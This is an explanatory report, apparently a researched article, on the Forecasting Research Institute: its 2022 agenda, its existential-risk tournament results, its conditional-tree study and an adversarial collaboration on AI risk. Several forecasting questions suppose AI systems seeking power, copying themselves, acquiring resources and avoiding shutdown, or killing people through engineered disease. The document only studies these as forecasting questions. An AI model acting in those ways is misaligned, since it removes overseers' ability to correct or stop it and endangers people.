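# The Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 launch and what came of its agenda

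## What did the 2022 announcement promise?

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) studies how people, and lately AI systems, predict events, and how to make their predictions useful to decision-makers. Its chief scientist is Philip Tetlock, a psychologist at the University of Pennsylvania known for measuring the accuracy of people's political predictions. FRI convenes panels of experts and skilled forecasters to make predictions about AI progress, bioweapons and nuclear risk, according to its page *About FRI*.

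FRI introduced itself on 13 December 2022 with a short post on the Effective Altruism (EA) Forum, the discussion site of a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. In *Announcing the Forecasting Research Institute (we're hiring)* (Tegan, 2022), Tegan McCaslin, one of the first staff, justified founding it by arguing that every decision rests on some prediction, so better predictions should lead to better decisions. But an accurate forecast only helps if it answers a question a decision-maker has and the decision-maker reads it. McCaslin more or less conceded this when she wrote that interest in forecasting was growing fast, but the practice had "yet to realize its potential as a tool to inform decision-making".

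### Tetlock's tournaments and how they kept score

FRI grew out of a contest that IARPA, the research wing of the US intelligence community, ran from 2011 to 2015. Five university teams competed to predict world events. Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, recruited thousands of volunteers, who put probabilities on more than 500 events, such as who would become president of Russia in 2012. The questions typically resolved within a year. *Mathematically aggregating experts' predictions of possible futures* gives the example of whether Turkey would release the Kurdish leader Abdullah Ocalan before 1 April 2013.

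IARPA ranked the teams by Brier score. For each possible outcome, one takes the gap between the forecast probability and what happened (1 if the outcome occurred, 0 if it did not), squares it, and adds up the squares. Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, use the question of whether Bashar al-Assad would lose Syria's presidency by the end of 2016. Suppose a forecaster gives 60% to his staying and 40% to his going. If he stays, the score is (1 − 0.6)² + (0 − 0.4)² = 0.32. If he goes, it is (0 − 0.6)² + (1 − 0.4)² = 0.72. Lower is better: zero is perfect, 2 is the worst possible, and a forecaster who always answers 50% gets 0.5. (The chapter prints 0.16 and 0.36 for the two cases, which are the values one gets by counting only one of the two outcomes. Researchers use both conventions, so a bare Brier score means little until one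 knows which.)

Under this rule, forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes 60% can expect an average score of 0.48 by saying so, and a worse 0.66 by claiming 90%. But a forecast can be scored only once the outcome is known, so forecasts about 2100 can't be scored for decades. The rule also makes it hard to compare forecasters on rare events. If an event does not happen, a forecast of 1% scores 0.0002 and a forecast of 0.1% scores 0.000002, so it takes a very large number of questions to tell which forecaster judged the risk better, even though a tenfold difference in the chance of a catastrophe could matter enormously to a government.

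Within those limits, the Good Judgment Project did very well, winning in all four years. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014), in *Forecasting Tournaments*, credit training against cognitive biases, incentives for rigorous thinking in teams and prediction markets, elite teams of the best performers, and better algorithms for combining forecasts. Mellers, McCoy and colleagues (2023), in *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting*, report that the training alone improved accuracy by 6% to 11% each year. The algorithms gave more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, then often moved the average further from 50%, for example from 70% to 90%. The reasoning was that forecasters who each hold different evidence know more as a group than their average suggests.

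Tetlock said the project beat rival university teams by 30% to 70%, and a prediction market of intelligence analysts with access to classified information by 25% to 30%. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* collects these figures and interprets them as percentage reductions in Brier score. The figures come from the winning team, though IARPA ran and scored the contest.

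"Superforecaster" was originally a rank in this contest, given to the top 2% of the project's forecasters at the end of each year. Mellers and colleagues found that these forecasters stayed accurate across hundreds of questions, year after year, whereas they should have slipped back towards the average if they had only been lucky. Among all the forecasters, how often a person updated their forecasts was the strongest behavioural predictor of accuracy. "Superforecaster" has since come to mean a generalist with a proven record of accurate forecasts. That record consists mostly of geopolitical questions with answers inside a year, and the tournaments could not test whether the skill carries over to questions about the next century.

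### From proof of concept to practical tool

McCaslin described this earlier work as "a proof of concept" that did not show anyone how to use forecasting in practice. The researchers had chosen their experimental conditions to get the cleanest possible evidence about forecasting itself. That is a sensible way to find out whether forecasting skill exists, but it favours questions that will resolve promptly and without argument, and a minister or a foundation often most needs answers to other questions. Josh Rosenberg, FRI's chief executive, gave a similar history of the field when the institute was a little over three years old. In his *Comment on Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop*, he called the founding research "largely academic" and dated most serious efforts to serve decision-makers to the previous few years.

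Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had published a fuller version of the diagnosis nine months before the launch, in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*. They argued that tournaments as then run were poorly suited to existential risks, meaning threats to the survival of humanity, and described a trade-off between rigour and relevance. Questions that resolve soon can be scored strictly, but their bearing on the long-run danger is debatable. Questions directly about that danger may take decades to resolve, by which time it could be too late to act. They proposed a mixed portfolio and a second generation of tournaments that would also reward people for good questions, good explanations and good policy ideas. They did not think foreseeing a disaster was enough, and wrote that it would be "poor form" to celebrate having anticipated a train wreck that someone could have averted.

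Karger and colleagues addressed the objection that foresight isn't worth investing in if long-range accuracy falls quickly to chance. They answered that reducing risk may not require long-range forecasts. Forecasters who see only one to five years ahead, but revise their views promptly, could still guide smaller policy adjustments in time. This reply is reasonable, but it depends on early warning signs that really do precede the catastrophe, and on somebody picking the right ones. They admitted that nobody yet knew how fast the predictive links between early signs and later events would fade.

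The announcement very probably drew directly on this report. McCaslin referred readers to page 13 of an overview of conditional trees, and page 13 is where Karger and colleagues begin discussing how to write better questions, including the use of conditional trees.

### Two prongs and seven commitments

FRI divided its strategy into two prongs. The foundational prong would fill gaps in the science, and McCaslin named three: low-probability events, outcomes too distant or hidden to observe, and topics too complicated for a single forecast. The Brier score is inadequate for the first two. The translational prong would adapt forecasting to practical purposes by making questions more relevant to decisions, using forecasts to map important disagreements, and finding out where forecasting helps most.

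Under those headings McCaslin made seven fairly concrete commitments:

1. Analyse and report on the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), which had just finished and in which experts and skilled forecasters debated threats to humanity over the next century.
2. Run large, statistically powerful studies on a new research platform designed for forecasting experiments.
3. Develop a forecasting proficiency test that identifies accurate forecasters quickly and cheaply.
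4. Build "AI-risk conditional trees" with domain experts, to find nearer-term events that would signal a growing risk from AI.
5. Explore ways of judging and rewarding answers to far-future or unresolvable questions, such as reciprocal scoring, in which forecasters try to predict what another skilled group will forecast.
6. Conduct "Epistemic Audits" to help organisations reduce uncertainty, find the disagreements that matter for action, and guide their decisions.
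7. Work closely with selected organisations and policymakers on forecasting tools that fit their practical needs.

The two-year horizon, which ran to December 2024, applied to launching research projects, and McCaslin gave no date for finishing them. "Exploring" ways to judge unresolvable questions is a weaker commitment than "developing" a test. She also set no target number of audits or partner organisations, and no standard for deciding whether a forecast had improved a decision. FRI could therefore complete most of the list without settling whether forecasting had become the practical tool she described.

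Two of the items were already well advanced. The XPT had run from June to October, so only analysis and writing remained. McCaslin put the number of participants at over 200, while Rose Hadshar and FRI staff later counted 169 forecasters. The platform had funding. Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* (2022) records that the philanthropic funder Open Philanthropy recommended grants to FRI that same month, partly for a modular forecasting platform.

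The list is also narrower than the plan in the March report, where Karger and colleagues set out ten challenges. Several of these have a clear counterpart among the commitments. Conditional trees address the search for better questions, and the proficiency test bears on whom to recruit. Two other challenges, information hazards and explanation, got no project of their own. The first is the danger that a well-chosen question about, say, a pathogen helps someone who wants to do harm with it. On the second, the three researchers had warned that bare probabilities "win few hearts and minds" because people want to know what lies behind a number before they act on it. The XPT, a persuasion tournament, partly addressed this, but none of the new projects was mainly about explanation.

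### The team, the hiring round and two comments

McCaslin named a core team of six: Tetlock, Michael Page, Josh Rosenberg, Ezra Karger, Zachary Jacobs and herself. She did not say which of them founded the institute. Rosenberg later wrote that he co-founded it "with Phil Tetlock and others". Karger is an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago and the first author of the March report, for which Rosenberg provided research support. Outside contractors and collaborators worked alongside the six.

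The post also advertised jobs at FRI for research analysts, data analysts, content editors and research assistants. A month later Tegan (2023), in *Forecasting could use more gender diversity*, reported that about 80% of the applicants for the research analyst job were men, and urged women to apply. She added no commitments to those in the announcement, but she did describe the work. She said applicants did not need to be experienced forecasters, or even to enjoy forecasting, and that FRI would train the right person. Staff on some projects would work with prominent organisations to test forecasting tools, which fits the seventh commitment. She described her colleagues as a mixed group: an economist, a former lawyer, a political science graduate, someone with a philosophy background who had spent years at the charity evaluator GiveWell, and Tetlock, whom she did not place in a single field.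 She herself had dropped out of college and come to the subject through a job in AI forecasting.

She also thought that a field that failed to attract half the population would struggle to have real-world impact. The replies were mostly supportive and mostly about recruitment. One potential applicant was put off because the advertisement gave no upper limit for the salary.

The announcement received 167 points in votes and only two comments. In one, on 25 December, a prospective applicant for a research assistant job called the site "a little non specific" and asked for an example of a week's work. Nobody replied in the thread. A later advertisement, Forecasting Research Institute's *Research Assistant*, lists the kind of tasks the commenter asked about: reviewing literature, turning complex topics into forecasting questions, answering forecasters' queries, and helping to design and analyse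 experiments.

The other comment, from 17 December, was by a former military officer who thought the best chapter of *Superforecasting*, the 2015 book by Tetlock and the journalist Dan Gardner, was the tenth, "The Leader's Dilemma". The chapter is about how a leader can act decisively while keeping a good forecaster's doubts. He thought its ideas were the most relevant to putting forecasting into practice, but he saw little discussion of them among effective altruists. He admitted some bias, since the chapter confirmed much of what he already believed.

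Neither commenter in the thread challenged the agenda, or asked whether the projects were the right ones or how FRI would know if they had worked. The officer came closest, but he was not complaining about FRI, whose translational prong was meant to address the problem he had in mind. Still, his remark was a milder version of the main criticism the institute would later face. The post *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* argues much more harshly that the enthusiasm for forecasting "hasn't proven very useful".

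## What did the existential-risk tournament find, and how have its forecasts held up?

FRI published its analysis of the XPT, the first of the seven commitments, in July 2023 as *Forecasting Existential Risks*, a report of about 750 pages. Participants had stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, six weeks before the announcement.

In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger says he and Tetlock applied for funding in the summer of 2021. They had looked for a systematic survey asking a large group how likely various disasters were, and couldn't find one. People mostly quoted the philosopher Toby Ord, whose 2020 book *The Precipice* gave his personal estimates for risks from asteroids to AI and put the chance of an existential catastrophe within about a century at one in six.

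### Four stages and two kinds of forecaster

The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts, as Morris (2023) reports in *Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)*. Hadshar, in another FRI post, reverses the two numbers. FRI's full report divides its 80 experts into 32 on AI, 15 on long-run risks in general, 12 on biological risk, 12 on nuclear risk and 9 on climate. Hadshar's own table also has 88 superforecasters answering the AI questions, which would be impossible if only 80 took part.

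FRI advertised for experts, received more than 500 expressions of interest, and had analysts pick the best qualified based on their publications and work history, so the experts were not a random sample of their professions. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In a survey, 44% of the experts said they had spent over 200 hours in the previous year working directly on existential risk, compared with 11% of the superforecasters.

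Participants first made forecasts without seeing anyone else's. FRI then put superforecasters in teams with other superforecasters and experts in teams with other experts, and they discussed the questions and revised their forecasts. In the third stage, it merged superforecaster teams with expert teams, and the two groups began arguing with each other. In the last stage, each team looked at the other teams' forecasts, and its members updated their own again if they had learned something. Participants explained their forecasts throughout, and wrote more than five million words.

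All participants had to answer the core questions about extinction and catastrophe, for dates up to 2100. Each also got a random selection from 45 shorter-run questions on topics like AI progress, and could choose to answer more.

FRI paid participants for both accuracy and persuasion. For dates beyond 2030, it used reciprocal scoring, which rated people on how well they predicted the other participants' forecasts. For persuasion, it gave cash prizes to the people whose comments and explanations their teammates voted most useful.

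### The estimates for 2100

Karger said his team spent about six months on definitions, because earlier writers had used "AI risk" to mean anything from annoyance to extinction. The XPT defined a catastrophe as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years. Extinction included any fall in the human population below 5,000. The table gives the median forecasts for 2100, as Hadshar and Karger report them. In the two rows for any cause, the expert column covers all the experts. In the other rows, it covers specialists in that row's risk.

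| Risk by 2100 | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, any cause | 9% | 20% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | 2.13% | 12% |
| Extinction, any cause | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction caused by AI | 0.38% | 3% |
| Extinction caused by nuclear war | 0.07% | 0.5% |
| Extinction from non-human causes | 0.004% | 0.004% |

The last row covers asteroids, solar flares and similar risks, and Karger called the two groups' agreement there one of his favourite findings. If experts inflated every small probability, they should have inflated that one too. The groups agreed only where there is a long historical record to work from. People who gave high estimates for AI also tended to give high estimates for biological and nuclear risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, so part of the disagreement seems to be about how fragile the world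 is rather than about AI in particular.

The groups disagreed far less about what AI would be able to do than about its consequences. FRI defined an advanced AI system by a long list of capabilities. The experts' median date for such a system was 2046, and the superforecasters' was 2060. AI experts gave a 25% chance that world output would grow by more than 15% in at least one year before 2100, while superforecasters gave 2% to 3%.

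In a survey after the tournament, FRI asked people to suppose that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning roughly AI that can fully substitute for human labour, had arrived by 2070. Among those who answered, the superforecasters put the chance of extinction by 2100 at 1% under that assumption, compared with 0.225% for AI extinction without it. The experts' estimate rose from 2% to 6% with the assumption. These answers suggest that faster AI progress would raise the superforecasters' estimates considerably but still leave them well below the experts'. Their remaining doubts were about whether AI could or would kill everyone. Some teams pointed out that millions of people live in very remote places and that an AI would have little reason to make the effort to reach them. Others replied that there were many possible means, including engineered diseases, and that an AI might need to succeed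 only once.

The gap between 0.38% and 3% is less than three percentage points, but a government that multiplies probability by damage would get an answer about eight times as large using the experts' forecast. Clancy (2023) had a similar problem in *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk*, where his results depended heavily on which group's forecasts he used. He treated the XPT as the "gold standard" for forecasts of biological catastrophe, while warning that it might be wrong. Karger advised running such a calculation with both sets of forecasts and being less confident in any conclusion that changes.

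Both groups could also be wrong in the same direction. FRI asked several hundred members of the public the extinction questions. Their median forecasts were 5% for extinction from any cause and 2% for extinction from AI, between those of the two tournament groups. FRI then showed them the known probabilities of eight or ten rare events, which gave them no new information about AI or other extinction risks, and asked again. The medians fell to one in 15 million for any cause and one in 30 million for AI, each a drop by a factor of more than 500,000.

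One can't simply adopt the lower figures. When FRI removed the rarest events from the list, several people chose the lowest remaining number, so they may only have meant "very unlikely". An FRI employee, commenting on the release post in a personal capacity, expected a weaker effect among experts, who had already formed careful views, and among superforecasters, who are used to probabilities. A reader replied that even a thousandfold drop would transform the risk estimates. As of the 2024 interview, FRI had not run the test on experts or superforecasters. Until someone does, the XPT is better evidence of who is more worried than of how large the risks are.

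### Why the two sides did not converge

Morris reports that FRI had expected the debate to bring participants to similar probabilities, but that it did not do so on the questions where they disagreed most. The AI experts' forecast of human extinction from AI by 2100 fell from 6% to 3%, and the superforecasters' fell from 0.5% to 0.38%. The gap roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' figure was still about eight times the superforecasters', down from twelve. Karger was cautious about even this change. It was statistically significant only if the forecasts are treated as independent, which they were not, because participants had been reading each other's arguments for months. News about AI safety during those months could also have moved the experts.

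His main explanation was that people rarely change strongly held beliefs, and that FRI had perhaps not set up the debate well. Participants worked on an online platform, with no required meetings and nobody to help two people find the point on which they disagreed. He recalled exchanges in which an expert cited Ord's book, a superforecaster replied that it was one philosopher's opinion, and the discussion went no further.

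Participants who commented on FRI's release post gave similar accounts. One said that by the time superforecasters and experts met, everyone had been working on the tournament for months and nobody was required to keep posting, though he thought bias on both sides mattered more than fatigue. A second had wanted to set up calls to discuss the disagreements, and doubted that a comment thread was adequate for such complicated subjects. A third often waited more than a week for feedback, and by then had forgotten his own reasoning. He also felt no connection with his team of a dozen "mostly anonymous usernames".

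Only 39 of the 80 experts completed all four stages, compared with 72 of the 89 superforecasters. One commenter suggested that joining a tournament is natural for a superforecaster but strange for an expert, so the experts who joined and stayed may have been unusually open to odd ideas, such as AI ending humanity. This is speculation, but it could be tested. Karger also saw selection in the opposite direction. Three superforecasters turned him down because they thought the experts were plainly wrong about the risks, and some of the most worried experts may have been too busy working on those risks to spend 50 hours forecasting them.

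The results reached well beyond FRI's usual readers. *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a wiki page on the blog Astral Codex Ten, reproduces the opening of a July 2023 post in which Scott Alexander called them "this month's big news in forecasting". His readers commented on how the tournament was run, and one person who collected their comments concluded that some of the superforecasters weren't very good. These anecdotes can't show how common poor work was, but they make it harder to treat the stalemate as the best that two well-informed groups could do.

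FRI's published explanation is more psychological. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (*International Journal of Forecasting*, 2025), Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues argue that the result would be puzzling if the participants had been ideal reasoners who adjust their beliefs to each new piece of evidence, but less so if they were ordinary people who looked for confirmation of their beliefs, and did so more freely the further off the risk of an embarrassing score was. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how worried others were about the long run.

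The second finding suggests that these participants misjudged their opponents. The first is weaker evidence, because someone who believes that AI will look ordinary for years and then become very dangerous would produce the same pattern of forecasts.

The journal version is much shorter than the 2023 report and has five authors instead of eleven. *Deep Analysis*, a comparison of the two texts that the review group The Unjournal had the AI model Claude produce, lists a new discussion of the Delphi method among the main additions. In a Delphi study, experts give anonymous estimates, see a controlled summary of the group's answers, and then revise their estimates. XPT participants were not necessarily anonymous after the first stage, and the researchers now concede that this "may have been a mistake", since people find it easier to change their minds in private. This seems to conflict with the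 view of the participant who wanted to know his teammates better, but combining private forecasts with live conversation could address both concerns.

The Unjournal had commissioned its own reviews of the 2023 report, and published *Evaluation 1 of "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2024) in July 2024. According to *Deep Analysis*, the reviewers objected that FRI had not measured how far the forecasts depended on one another, and that its confidence intervals did not capture the uncertainty properly. The intervals show how precisely FRI had estimated the group's median, not how unsure each forecaster was, so a narrow interval around 1% doesn't mean the risk is known to be close to 1%. The journal version comes with replication data, but *Deep Analysis* found that its statistical approach was essentially unchanged and that it included less discussion of the people who dropped out.

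### What had come true by 2025

FRI cannot yet check the estimates for 2100, but by mid-2025 it had answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. It published the scores that September. Its *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* summarises them, and the most striking are for four questions about AI. Three were about benchmarks, which are standard tests for AI systems: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading comprehension of long texts). The fourth asked when an AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI systems did so in July 2025. The table gives the probability each group assigned to what happened.

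| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The averages are the sums of the four figures, 38.9 and 98.5, divided by four. Both groups gave each result less than a 50% chance, but the experts thought the results considerably more likely. The four are not really separate tests, because the same rapid improvement in language models lies behind all of them, and a forecaster who didn't anticipate it would get all four wrong.

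Unlike with AI, both groups overestimated progress in climate technology, and the experts were further off. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from the superforecasters and $3.50 from the experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide directly from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from the superforecasters and 0.60 million from the experts. The experts expected faster progress than the superforecasters did in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. This may be part of the reason neither group was more accurate overall.

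Across all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both did far better than educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance from the middle of a ranking to the bottom 3%.

Individual forecasters did not beat two simple rules, one that assumes nothing will change and one that continues the current trend. FRI attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that move slowly. This explanation is fair, and the rules would presumably do badly in a year of sudden change. But decision-makers mostly want warning of sudden changes, and most forecasters were late on the clearest one in this set, AI.

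The median of the participants' forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecast by roughly one standard deviation. But there was only weak evidence that the medians beat the no-change rule, and no evidence that they beat trend extrapolation. For anyone using the XPT, its medians are probably a better guide than any single participant's forecasts, however impressive that participant is.

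### Whose long-run estimates to trust

Short-run accuracy did not show whose view of the next century deserved more weight, although FRI had hoped it would. FRI divided participants into four groups by accuracy and compared their estimates of risk by 2100. The correlations between accuracy and the estimates of each long-run risk were close to zero, and none was statistically significant. A year earlier, Karger had told Rodriguez and Harris that he expected the results to be "muddled".

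Many of the XPT's short-run questions couldn't help show whether worried or unworried forecasters were more likely to be right about 2100, because both gave similar probabilities. If both put 20% on some benchmark result in 2024, for example, the outcome isn't evidence for either side. Karger compared it to standing near the start of a curve that might be flat or exponential, where the two look much the same.

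The AI experts' better forecasts on benchmarks do not establish that they are right about extinction. That risk also depends on regulation, how companies behave and whether safety research succeeds, and the short-run questions tested little of that. The AI results do give superforecasters a reason to expect advanced AI sooner. Based on their own answers to the survey about AGI, that should raise their estimate of the risk, perhaps to around 1%. A later FRI study with 22 participants, which looked for better short-run tests of the AI disagreement, also ended with the two sides far apart.

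The next large batch of questions resolves in 2030 and covers world temperature, the cost of green hydrogen, the share of electricity from wind and solar, labour force participation in rich countries, and any use of nuclear weapons that causes significant casualties. The results will show whether people who forecast well over five to eight years hold different long-run views from those who forecast well over two or three. Both groups expected about two international health emergencies with at least 10,000 deaths by 2030.

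One question that separates the groups unusually well is whether Nick Bostrom, a philosopher known for his work on the dangers of superintelligent machines, will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%. If he does, the result will favour the experts by nine to one, but if he doesn't, it will favour the superforecasters by only 99 to 91. Most questions about unlikely events are lopsided in this way, and the extinction questions for 2030 are the extreme case. AI experts gave extinction from AI by that year a 0.02% chance and superforecasters 0.0001%, so humanity's survival until then will be almost no evidence of which group was right.

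## Which of the planned projects were delivered?

The XPT's short-run questions revealed little about whose view of the next century to trust, and FRI had not measured beforehand which answers would change anyone's mind. Experts commented only informally on the draft questions, as McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues acknowledge in *Conditional Trees* (2024). That report was FRI's attempt to do better, and it delivered the promised conditional trees for AI risk, built with domain experts. FRI released it on 12 August 2024, four months before the two-year horizon ended, having begun experimenting with the method in May 2022, seven months before the announcement.

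### Questions that would change minds

A conditional tree links a distant outcome, in this case human extinction caused by AI by 2100, to earlier events that would make it more or less likely. FRI interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees first estimated the probability of extinction, then suggested events that would raise it a lot and that they thought had at least a 10% chance of happening by 2030. They picked the best event, made it more specific, and estimated the probability of extinction if it happened. They then did the same for 2050 and 2070. Those dates were too late for people who expected AI to advance quickly, so interviewers began letting them choose their own. FRI offered $1,000 to anyone whose interview led to one of the most valuable questions.

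Many of the ideas were too vague to score, so FRI staff turned them into 75 precise questions. One expert suggested the arrival of an advanced AI that makes plans and is "strategically-aware", as defined by Joe Carlsmith, who writes about AI risk. The question became whether Carlsmith would say by 2030 that he was at least 90% confident such a system existed.

Eight superforecasters judged each question in about a minute, and FRI used these judgements to help shorten the list. The superforecasters then rated 13 of the 75 questions more carefully, spending about 20 minutes on each. For comparison, they also rated ten popular AI questions from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold.

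FRI ranked the questions by "value of information", meaning how much a person should expect the answer to change their estimate. Suppose someone puts the risk at 10% and thinks there is a 20% chance of an event that would raise their estimate to 26%. If the event doesn't happen, their estimate should fall to 6%, because the two estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average 10% (0.2 × 26 + 0.8 × 6 = 10). The expected shift is 0.2 × 16 + 0.8 × 4 = 6.4 percentage points.

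FRI did not use percentage points, because they make every change look tiny for someone who starts near zero. It measured a move from an old probability q to a new probability p by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

p × ln(p/q) + (1 − p) × ln((1 − p)/(1 − q))

In the example this gives 0.104 for the rise to 26% and 0.010 for the fall to 6%, so the expected value is 0.2 × 0.104 + 0.8 × 0.010, or about 0.029. FRI then divided this by the maximum, which is the value of learning for certain whether the extinction will happen. For someone who puts the probability at 10%, the maximum is 0.325, so this crux would capture about 9% of it.

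By that measure, the interview questions resolving by 2030 were on average nine times as informative as the popular ones, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.025). Those resolving later were eleven times as informative, but with so few raters this difference could have been chance (p = 0.10). Two of the popular questions, about AI-made films and chess-playing language models, scored 0.00%.

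The scores behind the ratio are less impressive. The interview questions for 2030 averaged only 1.2% of the maximum, so the answer to a typical one would remove about a hundredth of a superforecaster's uncertainty. The comparison also favoured the interview questions because the same eight superforecasters had helped select them from a longer list, whereas FRI chose the platform questions from a pool of 265, mainly for their popularity. Screening all 265 in the same way might have turned up good questions that few people had noticed.

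FRI also surveyed 11 experts who were worried about AI, and each expert rated a few of the questions. On average, these experts put the risk of extinction at about 17%, compared with 0.25% for the superforecasters. The table shows how much of the maximum value each group got from five of the questions. An "aligned" AI here is, roughly, one that reliably does what its developers intend.

| Event | Superforecasters | Experts |
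|---|---|---|
| By 2030, AI systems stop many people from voting, travelling or using their money | 3.55% | 1.26% |
| By 2030, pathogens that could cause extinction become feasible | 1.37% | 0.18% |
| By 2050, developers have to shut down an expensive AI that has sought power | 1.59% | 3.00% |
| By 2070, AI investment is high, alignment looks very hard and politicians pay too little attention | 0.54% | 10.19% |
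| By 2070, no aligned AGI exists | 0.37% | 14.71% |

Four to eight people answered each question, so one unusual opinion could decide a ranking. The superforecasters' top question, at 6.34%, was whether AI would unintentionally kill more than a million people and the world would then fail to reduce the danger. It ranked first largely because of a single respondent. Within each group, none of the differences between individual questions was statistically significant.

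The questions for 2050 and 2070 were far more informative to the experts than those for 2030, averaging 5.9% of the maximum compared with 0.63%, and the difference was statistically significant. This is a problem for a method meant to find early signals. If the experts are right, the best evidence will arrive decades from now, which could be too late given their own view of the risk.

The answers are also hard to turn into advice. The absence of an aligned AGI by 2070 would make the superforecasters slightly less worried, probably because they would assume that nobody had built an AGI at all. A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary post was surprised that the experts thought extinction more than twice as likely after a "warning shot" as without one. He wrote that such an incident might show that AI is dangerous, but could also push governments into acting. The experts' figures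 describe what they would believe after seeing the event, not what it would cause. A government can use them to decide when to worry, but not which events to prevent.

Many of the superforecasters also struggled at first to give consistent answers. Someone who gives extinction a 0.25% chance and an event a 6% chance cannot consistently put the chance of extinction if that event happens above about 4.2%, since 6% of anything higher would exceed 0.25%. FRI's survey flagged such errors and prompted people to revise their answers. McCaslin and colleagues concede that nobody knows how accurate conditional forecasts are, and that the process took too much labour for most uses. They suggest shorter interviews, fewer questions and help from language models. FRI also ran a version on baseball games, where accuracy could be checked quickly, but left the results for future work.

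### Two months of arguing about AI

All eight superforecasters had already spent weeks debating AI risk with people who disagreed with them. In April and May 2023, FRI ran an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find evidence that would move one side or the other. The announcement did not name this project, but the project fitted its aim of using forecasts to map important disagreements. FRI published the results in March 2024 as *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues (2025) published a journal version, *Belief updating in AI-risk debates*, in *Risk Analysis*.

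FRI designed the study partly to address complaints about the XPT's debates. It recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people concerned about AI. Participants had moderated video calls in pairs and had to summarise each other's views before looking for cruxes. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

Both groups' views barely changed. The concerned group's median forecast of the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100 fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The concerned group's drop was only partly due to the debate. Six of its members lowered their forecasts, and three of those said this was because policymakers and the public had started paying attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

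Each side could state the other's main arguments fairly accurately, so poor communication doesn't explain the stalemate well. Both sides also expected powerful AI. The sceptics gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform humans at more than 95% of economically relevant intellectual work, and the concerned group gave 88%. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the sceptics not until 2450. Their median forecasts for a broader set of very bad outcomes over the next thousand years were much closer, at 40% for the concerned group and 30% for the sceptics. So a large part of the dispute is about how fast the world can change. The sceptics started from the assumption that it usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived.

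Participants and staff proposed about 250 possible cruxes and collected forecasts on the best 33. One of the strongest was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find by 2030 that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Learning the answer was expected to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5, a reduction of roughly 5%. Faster economic growth, which comes up often in public debates about AI, was a weak crux.

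The small figure is not very surprising. If a sceptic at 0.1% saw more than a 10% chance of later moving to 1% or above, their estimate should already be higher than 0.1%. A single crux can still close most of a wide gap if both sides agree on what the event would mean for the risk and disagree only about how likely it is, but FRI found no crux like that. FRI also did not ask how participants would react if several cruxes resolved the same way, which seems the most likely way for them to change their minds substantially. The most useful result of the exercise is probably its account of what would persuade each side. The sceptics wanted demonstrations of dangerous behaviour and gave little weight to long theoretical arguments, while the concerned group cared most about progress in alignment research.

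### Rewarding answers nobody can check

Reciprocal scoring, which FRI had promised to explore, was older than the institute. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, proposed splitting skilled forecasters into two separate teams and rewarding each person for predicting the other team's median. The penalty is the squared distance:

penalty = (your forecast − the other team's median)²

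If the other team's median is 5%, someone who said 3% gets a penalty of 4 and someone who said 8% gets a penalty of 9, because the penalty is the squared difference in percentage points. It can be calculated without waiting for the event.

The hope is that strangers will find the truth the easiest thing to agree on. Karger, Monrad and their co-authors illustrate this with three forecasters who estimate how many people pandemics will kill over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They could all say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling, and in each case nobody would gain by switching alone. But if everyone knows that one of them always does the serious work, and expects careful work to lead to the same answer, the other two have to do it as well. The method therefore needs forecasters with strong reputations.

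In the first of two experiments, Karger and colleagues randomly assigned people to reciprocal scoring, ordinary accuracy scoring or a control group with neither. The questions were ones whose answers could be checked later, such as commodity prices and the weather. The two scored groups were about equally accurate, and both were more accurate than the control group. In the second experiment, superforecasters estimated how 13 US government policies would affect deaths from COVID-19.

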